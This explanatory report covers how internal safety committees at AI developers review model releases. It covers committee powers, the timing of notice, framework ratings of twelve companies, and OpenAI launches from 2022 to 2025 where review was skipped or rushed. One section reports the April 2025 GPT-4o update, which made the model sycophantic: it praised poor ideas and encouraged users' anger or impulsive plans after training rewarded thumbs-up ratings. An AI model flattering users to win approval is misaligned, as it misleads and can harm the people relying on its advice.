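# Internal safety committees at AI developers: when they are told, and what they can stop

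## What internal safety committees decide, and when a release is settled

An internal safety committee reviews whether an artificial intelligence (AI) developer may train, use or release a model. It sits within the company or on its board of directors. Its members read reports on what the model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and on how well its safeguards hold up. They then give an opinion or, in some companies, a ruling. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has two such committees. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is made up of staff, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee that can halt releases.

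Suppose a safety committee receives the test results for a new model the day after the company has announced the launch date. If the rules give the committee only the right to comment, its members can write a memo asking for a delay, but the executives can still launch on schedule. If the launch needs the committee's consent, the members can refuse. They have the same formal power as before the announcement, but it is much harder to use because they know a refusal would now force the company to retreat publicly. A month earlier, three more weeks of testing would have required only a small change to the project plan.

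### From training to public release

A release decision is the decision to make a model available outside the company, to a few testers or to the public. Much has already happened by then. Developers rarely publish what they would lose by stopping at a given step, but the resources each step ties up are clear enough to put the steps in a rough order.

The developer first trains the model by running text and other data through a large cluster of processors for weeks or months. Stopping a run wastes some of the processor time the company has paid for, but engineers save copies of the model along the way and can resume from the latest one. The model's capabilities can also be tested before the run ends. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they commonly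 include a timetable for tests during training, before deployment and after it.

The next step is often internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. Stix and colleagues expect developers to use the most advanced systems internally first, and to keep some of them internal for as long as they are in use. They note that Google had already used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Once engineers write their code with a model, withdrawing it slows all their other projects. A company that hopes to automate its own research also has a strong reason to keep going, since whoever is ahead can use the model to get further ahead. Stopping therefore starts to get harder before any customer has heard of the model. A committee whose remit begins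 with the release decision misses this step, which is why Stix and colleagues propose a separate board and a separate team to oversee internal use. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's graded comparison of nine companies, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of after it.

Before release, staff and sometimes outside testers measure the model's dangerous capabilities and try to break its safeguards. If there is no launch date yet, a bad result does little more than delay the company. Managers usually set a date internally first, and then the sales team makes promises, partner companies prepare their own products and other teams plan around it. A public announcement follows. At some point in this process, which can be called the commitment point, stopping the release becomes much more damaging to the organisation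 than it was before. A promise to one large customer can bring this about weeks before the announcement, so committee members who treat the press release as their warning may already be too late.

Many developers then begin with a limited release to selected testers or customers. The company can still withdraw their access, with an apology and perhaps a refund. A public release is harder to reverse because customers build products on the model, and withdrawing it breaks those products. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone with the right hardware run the model), it can no longer withdraw the model because other people have copies.

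A company can still withdraw a model after release if the model runs only on the company's own servers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days under an export-control directive. That order was legally binding. An internal committee that wanted to suspend a model would have to persuade the people who had just launched it, or the board above them.

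### Powers and timing

Internal committees can hold four kinds of power. Advisory power lets a committee give an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. Suspensive power lets it hold a decision until it has finished its review, but not refuse for good. An approval right, or veto, means the decision cannot take effect unless the committee agrees. A reversal right lets it undo a decision that others have already made. Whichever power a committee has, a higher authority may override it by going ahead despite its objection.

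The other variable is when committee members learn of the decision. Notice is late if it comes after the commitment point. The examples below assume that an announced date marks that point and that nobody overrides the committee.

| Power | Told before a launch date exists | Told after the company announces the date | Told after public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Members ask for a month of extra security tests, and managers plan the launch around them. | Members ask for a delay, and the chief executive launches on the day anyway. | Members suggest stricter filters for a model that customers already use. |
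| Suspensive | Members hold the scheduling meeting until the testers report. Nobody outside notices. | Members hold the launch for ten days, and the company has to explain the slip. | Members hold the rollout to more countries, while existing users keep access. |
| Approval | Members refuse the launch plan, and engineers retrain the model. | Members refuse, and the company publicly withdraws its date. | Members have nothing left to approve until the next version. |
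| Reversal | Members end staff use of a model that managers had cleared for internal deployment. | Members cancel the launch that managers had approved. | Members order the company to switch off public access, and customers' products stop working. |

The middle column shows that every power except the advisory one can still stop the launch. The other three differ in what happens if the members do nothing, and committees often do nothing for a while after receiving a long report. Under an approval right, inaction blocks the release. Under a suspensive power, the release waits only as long as the rules allow for the review. Under a reversal right, the release goes ahead, and the members have to act against a decision the company is already carrying out. A reversal right is worth little without a right to information, because the company can act without asking the committee, and the members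 can't reverse a decision they don't know about.

Late notice can weaken a committee's right to approve releases. The executives who control the timetable can leave members so little time that they must either approve a release without reading the material or make an expensive decision to refuse it. A power to suspend the release works better in that case, because members can ask for time without claiming that the model is dangerous.

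### Who appoints the members, and who informs them

A staff group is made up of employees whom executives ordinarily choose and can reassign or dismiss, and it gets its evidence from the teams that built or tested the model. At OpenAI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on its planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews both and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Amazon has no such standing committee. The team that runs the tests reports any model past a critical threshold directly to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice-president in charge of the team that developed it. The senior vice-president therefore has a direct interest in the launch.

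Directors ordinarily appoint a board committee from among themselves. The chief executive cannot dismiss its members as he or she can dismiss employees, although a chief executive with the board's confidence may well influence who sits on it. Such a committee is more independent than a staff group but usually worse informed, because its members meet a few times a year and depend on management for most of what they know. A right to demand reports helps only if someone has told them there is something to ask about.

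Outside advisory boards consist of people who work elsewhere, such as academics or former officials. The company typically invites the members, sets the terms and can dissolve the board, and it decides what they see. Their main protection is that they do not rely on a salary from the company and can resign publicly.

All three kinds of body thus tend to get their information from the people whose decision they are reviewing. Companies in other industries, especially finance, partly address this through internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's risk management works. Schuett (2023) describes the usual arrangement in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Those who make and sell the product form the "first line" and are responsible for its risks. Specialists in a second line support and challenge them. Internal audit forms a third line that is organisationally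 independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, which gives directors a source of information besides the executives. Schuett concedes that senior management can capture the auditors and that audit slows a company down. Audit also depends on individuals being able to spot bad practice, which is hard in a field where good practice is still unsettled.

### What twelve developers have put in writing

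Most of what outsiders know about these committees comes from the safety frameworks that developers publish, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In a December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues, all at the French nonprofit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). One researcher initially scored governance and another scored everything else, then two more checked the results for consistency. The median overall score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

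These figures measure what companies have written in their frameworks, so a company can score well while ignoring its own framework, and a careful company scores badly if its framework is thin. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report. They also scored only whether a commitment was present, not how well it would work.

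OpenAI, Anthropic and the South Korean internet company Naver are the three developers credited with board oversight. Including Anthropic is generous, since according to the same passage it has no designated risk committee. It scored 25% because its board approved changes to the policy and received the reports on capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90%, and the other nine developers scored 10% or less.

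| Criterion | OpenAI | Naver | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk decisions | 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Governing body outside the board | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| Committee that advises management on risk | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| People who can challenge management | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Risk reports to senior management and board | 75% | 10% | 75% |
| Stated frequency of model tests | 0% | 90% | 100% |
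| Risk governance as a whole | 35% | 18% | 49% |

The two 90% scores in the first row represent quite different powers. Naver's framework leaves the final decision on risk to the board or its risk management committee, which on paper is a right of approval. At OpenAI, leadership decides, a board committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board may then reverse it. A board could have that power, and receive the 90% score, even if it learned of a launch only afterwards. The sixth row also matters because OpenAI's framework contained no testing schedule, so it set no date after which the SAG or the board could complain that results were overdue. Anthropic tied its tests to fixed time intervals and to increases in computing power, and Naver tied its tests to every three months or a sixfold rise in performance.

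Anthropic's 75% in the second row is for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board. The Trust received deployment decisions and the reports behind them after the decisions were made but before the release. All of Anthropic's scores refer to version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for having a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, the best result for any element of decision-making. An executive usually makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues find that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion without enough challenge from the board. At OpenAI, the leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, and it can decide without the SAG's participation. At Anthropic, under the version of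 the policy they assessed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, made the final decision. Only G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, had a formal risk committee at management level, made up of two heads of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Seven companies, including OpenAI, scored 0% on internal audit.

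Rules about who must be told of a launch, and how long before, need no new science, and other industries have them. The case for leaving such matters to a company's discretion is therefore much weaker than the case for discretion over thresholds. Discretion over thresholds is reasonable because nobody yet knows which tests predict harm or where the thresholds should lie, and a rigid rule written today may be the wrong one next year. Stelling and colleagues grant that this discretion may be pragmatic. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each governance criterion would score 75%, while the median is 20%.

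SaferAI published an earlier round of ratings, on 65 criteria, in July 2025, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). It revised the text of the December assessment in 2026 and does not appear to have issued a new edition since. The closest thing to an update is the Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026, which used a different method. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including published documents and company surveys. For governance and accountability they gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. The index includes a recommendation that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG, so the discretion SaferAI found there was still in place. At Google DeepMind it remained unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. An earlier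 version of the company's framework named three councils that took part in deployment reviews, but in the version that replaced it Stelling and colleagues found only a reference to the "appropriate governance function".

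## OpenAI launches from 2022 to 2025 in which review was skipped, squeezed or outweighed

In 2021, before OpenAI had published a safety framework of its own, it set up the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft, its largest investor, to jointly review risky models before launch. Four later releases raised doubts about how well OpenAI's reviews worked. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on people in India without the DSB's clearance. In 2023, according to OpenAI's former technology chief, chief executive Sam Altman wrongly told her that the lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review. In 2024 safety testers had about a week to test GPT-4o, and in 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

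### What the Deployment Safety Board reviewed

Microsoft (2023) described the DSB in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was due for review before its first release or "downstream deployment", such as its use in a Microsoft product. Staff from both companies prepared a file for the DSB on the risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done to reduce them. The file could include outside evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. By October 2023 several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. After a DSB review, Microsoft ran its own review to check that the safeguards worked in each product built on the model.

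Microsoft described the DSB without naming its members, giving the number of seats each company held, or explaining what would happen if the two sides disagreed. It did name Brad Smith, its president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, as co-chairs of its Responsible AI Council, which dealt with hard questions inside Microsoft. Scott had also been one of the two main advocates of investing in OpenAI. If the DSB's members held similar posts, they too had commercial reasons to want the models released.

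It is also unclear whether the DSB had an approval right. Microsoft called the board's task a "review", but journalists have written of approval and clearance, which suggests that a launch needed its consent. The companies' commercial agreement was much more explicit. According to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from a lawsuit against OpenAI, Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure. Those decisions needed a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto. The public description of the DSB contains no comparable voting rule.

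### The evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Much of what outsiders know about the events of 2022 and 2023 comes from that lawsuit, which Elon Musk brought in 2024. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury watched recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, also testified.

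All four spoke under oath, and three of them had some reason to be critical. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned after a few days, and Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company. The exhibits are biased too, because Musk's side chose them to support its case, as GeekWire points out. OpenAI won the trial (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits*, 2026). The outcome decided Musk's claims against the company, but not whether a given witness was right about a given launch.

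The other main source is an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in the New Yorker in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the documents included memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and by Dario Amodei, who left to co-found Anthropic. The memos are records from the time, but both men had fallen out with Altman or were about to when they wrote them.

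### GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. Some people in India had used it the year before without knowing, because Microsoft was testing it in Bing. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises the New Yorker's account of the test. OpenAI had reportedly advised against it, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the DSB.

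Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Microsoft therefore admits the tests took place, while the claims that OpenAI advised against them and that they lacked clearance come from the New Yorker's reporting.

By Microsoft's own later description, the DSB had to review a model before its first release or its use downstream. The Bing test put an unreleased model into a Microsoft product used by the public. That seems to be exactly the case the rule was written for, even if Microsoft could have argued that a routine trial on a small share of users was not a release. Microsoft's 2023 paper notes that GPT-4 did go through the DSB at some point, so a statement that the board had "reviewed GPT-4" could be true even though people in India had used the model first.

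OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, too late to prevent it. Someone told McCauley about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also lists the India test among the things Altman failed to tell the board. It is unclear whether he was hiding it. According to the New Yorker's account, as relayed by Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against the test, so at least some of its staff knew that Microsoft was planning one. But the same account says Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI's leadership at the time. Altman may not have known by the day of the meeting, in which case OpenAI's half of a joint safety board had failed to find out what its partner was doing. If he did know, he left the directors to hear about it from someone else.

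Hagey's reporting also shows that the directors normally heard about the DSB's decisions from Altman. In the winter of 2022 he told them that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman may have misremembered or exaggerated, but the directors would have spotted the error at once if the DSB had sent them its decisions directly.

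Toner and McCauley testified that they had no notice of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 either, and learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She had told the same story on a podcast two years before the trial, adding that Altman always had an innocuous explanation when directors raised a concern (Fortune, 2024). Altman said that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about this release.

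His explanation is a fair answer to whether ChatGPT needed a new safety review, but it does little to answer the complaint about notice. The directors could not judge for themselves whether the launch mattered, because Altman had in effect decided that for them. It turned out to matter a great deal, as ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, though perhaps nobody at OpenAI expected that in November.

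OpenAI also had financial reasons to avoid a quarrel with Microsoft over India. According to GeekWire's account of the court documents, the two companies began negotiating in the summer of 2022 over the $10 billion that Microsoft invested the following January. Murati testified that Altman considered a $100 million revenue target important for continued funding from Microsoft. This evidence does not link the negotiations to the handling of the Bing test. Still, OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power and its next round of funding, and OpenAI's half of the DSB would have had to object to a product made by the other half's employer.

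Campbell thought the India test posed little risk but set a bad precedent. Early GPT-4 could write persuasive falsehoods and behave erratically, but it was not going to help anyone cause a catastrophe. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the New Yorker that the breach was "kind of completely ignored". If so, Microsoft learned that it could bypass the DSB without consequences, just before OpenAI's models became much more capable and profitable.

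### GPT-4 Turbo, 2023

On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, so someone had to decide whether a modified version needed its own review. The capability thresholds did not settle this automatically, because people have to test a new version to know whether it has reached one.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

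Sutskever had already raised the episode in 2023, in a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct that he wrote for the independent directors. He conceded under oath that he knew about the episode only from Murati, who had supplied the screenshots. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive whose legal opinion was in dispute, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had eventually gone through the DSB or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. The memo is good evidence that Murati made the complaint at the time and did not invent it for the trial, but it isn't independent evidence of what happened.

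Musk's lawyers went further than Murati's testimony, contending that Altman had released the model without any safety review after falsely telling others that none was necessary. They put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom they had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to a trial report by the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he answered that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts, and he had earned at least $300,000 on the case. But his principle is sound, because if directors excused every skipped review that did no harm, executives could skip any review they expected the model to pass, without anyone checking whether they were right.

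In press accounts of his testimony, Altman replied in general terms. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest. OpenAI dismissed Musk's allegations as sour grapes intended to help Musk's own company. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination. In that account, his defence was that he believed himself to be an honest and trustworthy businessperson. He may have misunderstood a lawyer's passing remark, or heard a "probably not" as a "no".

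Whether this was a misunderstanding or a falsehood matters more for judging Altman than for judging the DSB. Either way, the head of the company that wanted to release the model was also the person reporting that it was exempt from review, and the DSB's protection depended on Murati doubting what he told her. If exemptions had required a lawyer's signature and a copy to the DSB, its members could have corrected his claim with a single email.

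More broadly, the directors no longer knew which of Altman's statements to rely on. Toner testified to a pattern of behaviour that included resisting the board's oversight, and said that no single event had led to his dismissal. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts" about what he was telling them. Murati, quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, complained that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Such behaviour is especially harmful to a review process, because the legal department, the technical staff and the directors each hear about a release separately.

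On 17 November, eleven days after the announcement of GPT-4 Turbo, the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Microsoft publicly offered to hire him and his team, executives warned that the company would collapse without him, and within five days OpenAI had announced his return with a new board. Campbell testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Dismissing the chief executive is also a poor way to control releases, because directors cannot do it each time they hear of a launch too late, and it risks the whole company over what may have begun as a missing review.

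### GPT-4o, May 2024

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, which could work with speech and images as well as text. This time the company did run its safety tests, but reportedly in about a week. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* (2024) summarises the Washington Post's account, which cites three people familiar with the matter. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had already chosen. One of the three said that "we basically failed at the process".

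OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests began. The party would have been easy to cancel, but the invitations suggest that the people in charge did not expect the results to change the date. A tester who found something worrying on the fifth day would have had to tell the leadership to call off a party and a public event, based on a protocol the company had barely used.

OpenAI's spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She said it had tested the model extensively, internally and with outsiders. A member of the preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, told the Post that the team had completed all the tests on a compressed timetable. The team member also said that this had not been the best way to test and that OpenAI was rethinking its approach.

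These accounts are compatible, because a team can run every test on its list and still have no time to follow up an odd result, try a cleverer attack or repeat a test after the engineers have changed the model. Lack of time is a particular problem for dangerous-capability tests. A model that fails a task at first may succeed a few days later with better instructions, so a short test tends to understate what the model can do. The anonymous critics did not claim, however, that GPT-4o had dangerous abilities that the tests missed, and a week may well have been enough for a model only moderately more capable than GPT-4. But the leadership set the one-week schedule before anyone had the results that would have shown whether it was enough.

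OpenAI was more patient with the new voice feature, which it postponed for further safety tests. Release was then expected in the autumn, although the company's presentation had led many users to expect the feature immediately. Delay was therefore still possible after an announcement, but it meant disappointing customers, which OpenAI was willing to do for a single feature while the rest of the model went out on schedule. Dividing a launch this way lets reviewers ask for one feature to be delayed, which is a smaller request than delaying the whole model.

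These accounts of GPT-4o do not mention the DSB. OpenAI's own testers were short of time, and earlier notice of the launch would have helped them only if they had also received the finished model earlier. They needed a minimum testing period that began when they received the final version, and a launch date that moved if the model arrived late. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a launch until safety concerns are addressed.

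### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that changed GPT-4o's behaviour. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and could encourage people's anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI published a post-mortem a week later, titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

Before the launch, automated evaluations of the updated model's behaviour looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked to the model reported that it felt slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it among its launch evaluations. The company gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests than to the testers' concerns and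 launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. It measured whether users liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score better. The training had the same weakness. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded afterwards that its changes had together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that did not depend on pleasing users, and OpenAI gave them the least weight. Releasing the update would still have looked reasonable to many managers at the time, because testers often dislike a change of tone and a company that held back every update on a hunch would release very little.

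Once complaints came in, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to make it less inclined to agree with users. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This was possible because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers and the old version still worked. The quick rollback limited the harm but didn't undo it, because people had already been taking the model's advice for several days, some of them presumably at a bad moment in their lives.

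The testers in this case knew about the update before the launch, had the chance to try it, and had their doubts heard by the people making the decision. The DSB in India and the safety team in May 2024 each lacked some of this. A right to earlier notice would have changed nothing, because the testers' opinion was only advisory. No rule required anyone to delay the launch because of it, or even to find out the reasons for it.

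To address this, OpenAI promised in the post-mortem to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates before launch, and announce even changes it considered minor. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

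The promise to block releases on qualitative evidence is the most important of these, because OpenAI can no longer excuse a launch by saying that nobody could measure the problem. But the promise does not specify how many testers must have doubts, or who decides whether those doubts are serious enough. It gives testers a stronger claim to be taken seriously but no vote, so a manager facing the same choice could still launch, though the manager would now have to explain why the doubts were not a reason to block. A modest power to delay releases would go further. If two or three testers reported that something was wrong, the update would wait a few days while they worked out what it was. The wait would have done OpenAI very little harm, since the existing model was already serving its users well.

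## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, from advice to an approval right

OpenAI's directors now have a routine way to hold back a release. Those who learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media in 2022 did not, though they could dismiss the chief executive. In December 2023, OpenAI's rules allowed directors to undo a release that management had already approved. By October 2025, the company had promised two state attorneys general that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), made up of four directors, would have a right of approval. The committee's chair has testified that the SSC formally asked for delays twice. But the published agreements do not specify how far ahead of a launch members must be told, and OpenAI's main announcements about its two most contested release decisions of 2026 do not mention the committee.

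### From reversing a release to delaying one

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, a month after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) made recommendations, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. To use that power, a director had to find out about the decision and then persuade the other directors to overrule Altman, who had just returned as chief executive.

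In May 2024, the month it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to advise the full board. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety and security processes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member, so he was helping to advise the board on how to oversee the company he ran.

The review led to a stronger committee, described in OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman left the committee. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The company's leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee, "along with the full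 board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns.

This power to delay releases was a considerable improvement on advice, but the wording does not make clear whether the four members could order a delay themselves or needed the full board, which still included Altman. It also sets no date for the briefing, so leadership could brief the members a month before a launch or the evening before. Somebody at the company also had to decide which releases were "major", the kind of judgement that went wrong with ChatGPT in 2022 and perhaps with GPT-4 Turbo a year later.

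In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would write a new safety framework with clear criteria for launches, and that the SSC would approve it. Approving the framework may matter as much as the power to delay a launch. Members approve the criteria before a particular model exists or has been promised to customers, so they can be strict without cancelling anything.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was nevertheless close to the old arrangement. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers at two advocacy groups that follow OpenAI's restructuring, it had the SAG judge which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. But leadership still made the final decisions, as Stelling and colleagues found, and the board could only reverse them.

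The SAG's position is also weak because its role depends mainly on a policy that OpenAI can rewrite when it likes. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. Under the California law, each violation of this framework can cost the company up to $1 million. Not For Private Gain points out that this enforceable document omits the three judgements assigned to the SAG.

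### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares. California and Delaware both supervise the nonprofit, and their attorneys general agreed not to object to the change in return for written commitments. The fullest published version of these commitments is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Paragraphs 8 to 11 set out what the SSC can do, what it may consider and what its chair is told.

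Paragraph 8 requires the directors of the PBC to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The rule expressly covers the SSC's decisions.

This is quite a radical rule for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and it bears directly on late notice. OpenAI's losses from cancelling an announced launch would be mostly commercial, such as sales, customers' goodwill and perhaps a partner's patience. Under paragraph 8, a director can't count those losses as a reason to go ahead. A director could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by letting a less careful competitor take the lead, an argument available for almost any launch. Another limit is that the paragraph applies to directors,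 not to the managers who choose the launch date.

Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and the PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. OpenAI must send the contract to the Attorney General but has not published it.

Suppose that OpenAI's managers plan to release a model on a Thursday and nobody tells the committee. If the directors have only a right of reversal, the release goes ahead, and they must later choose between leaving it alone and taking a working product away from customers. If the release needs the committee's approval, the managers break a contract by launching without it. Because they need an answer from the committee, they have a reason to send it the test results in good time. The approval right therefore makes it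 harder to leave the committee uninformed. It does less to prevent short notice, because a manager who expects the members to give way under pressure may still prefer to send them the results on Tuesday, two days before the release.

How much of this applies to OpenAI depends on what "effective" means. It could mean that managers need the SSC's approval before each major release. It could also mean only that the committee can stop a release it objects to, so a launch would go ahead if the members said nothing. The rights in paragraph 9 also apply to "processes and practices", so the committee might approve the procedure for releasing models without ever voting on a particular release. Only the contract would show which reading is right.

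It is also unclear when the right began. The memorandum describes it as consistent with practice before the restructuring and traces the committee's authority to a written board decision of 15 September 2024, which is also unpublished. Kolter similarly told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel...*, 2025). If so, the SSC may have been approving releases while OpenAI's public framework still described the board's role as reversing them.

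Paragraph 11 is clearer. The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks, "up to and including halting the release", even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. The members therefore don't have to show that a model has crossed a threshold in the framework. The problem with the April 2025 GPT-4o update was sycophancy, not bioweapons or cyberattacks, so a committee tied to thresholds for catastrophic risk would have had little basis for stopping it. With this power, the members could have acted on the testers' feeling that something was off, if someone had told them about it. But the power has no effect unless the members use it. If paragraph 9 turns out not to require consent for each release, OpenAI could release a model without the committee's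 approval while the members were unaware of a problem.

Paragraph 10 covers the SSC chair's access to information. The chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the PBC's. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives whatever that board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security. Kolter therefore no longer has to depend on Altman's summary of what another body decided, as the directors did in the winter of 2022. But the right covers only what reaches the PBC's board. Altman had not brought ChatGPT's launch to the directors, so a chair with full observation rights would not have heard about it in their meetings either.

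### Three weeks' notice for moving the headquarters

The memorandum does contain a notice rule. Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a weakening of the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The filing rules are detailed. For example, a notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts as filed on the next business day.

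| | Corporate change | Model release |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hear of it | The Attorney General | The SSC's chair, if the PBC's board does |
| Minimum notice | 21 days, in writing | None |
| If the file is incomplete | It does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin | No rule |
| Help with the review | Outside experts, at the nonprofit's expense | Staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests from the PBC |

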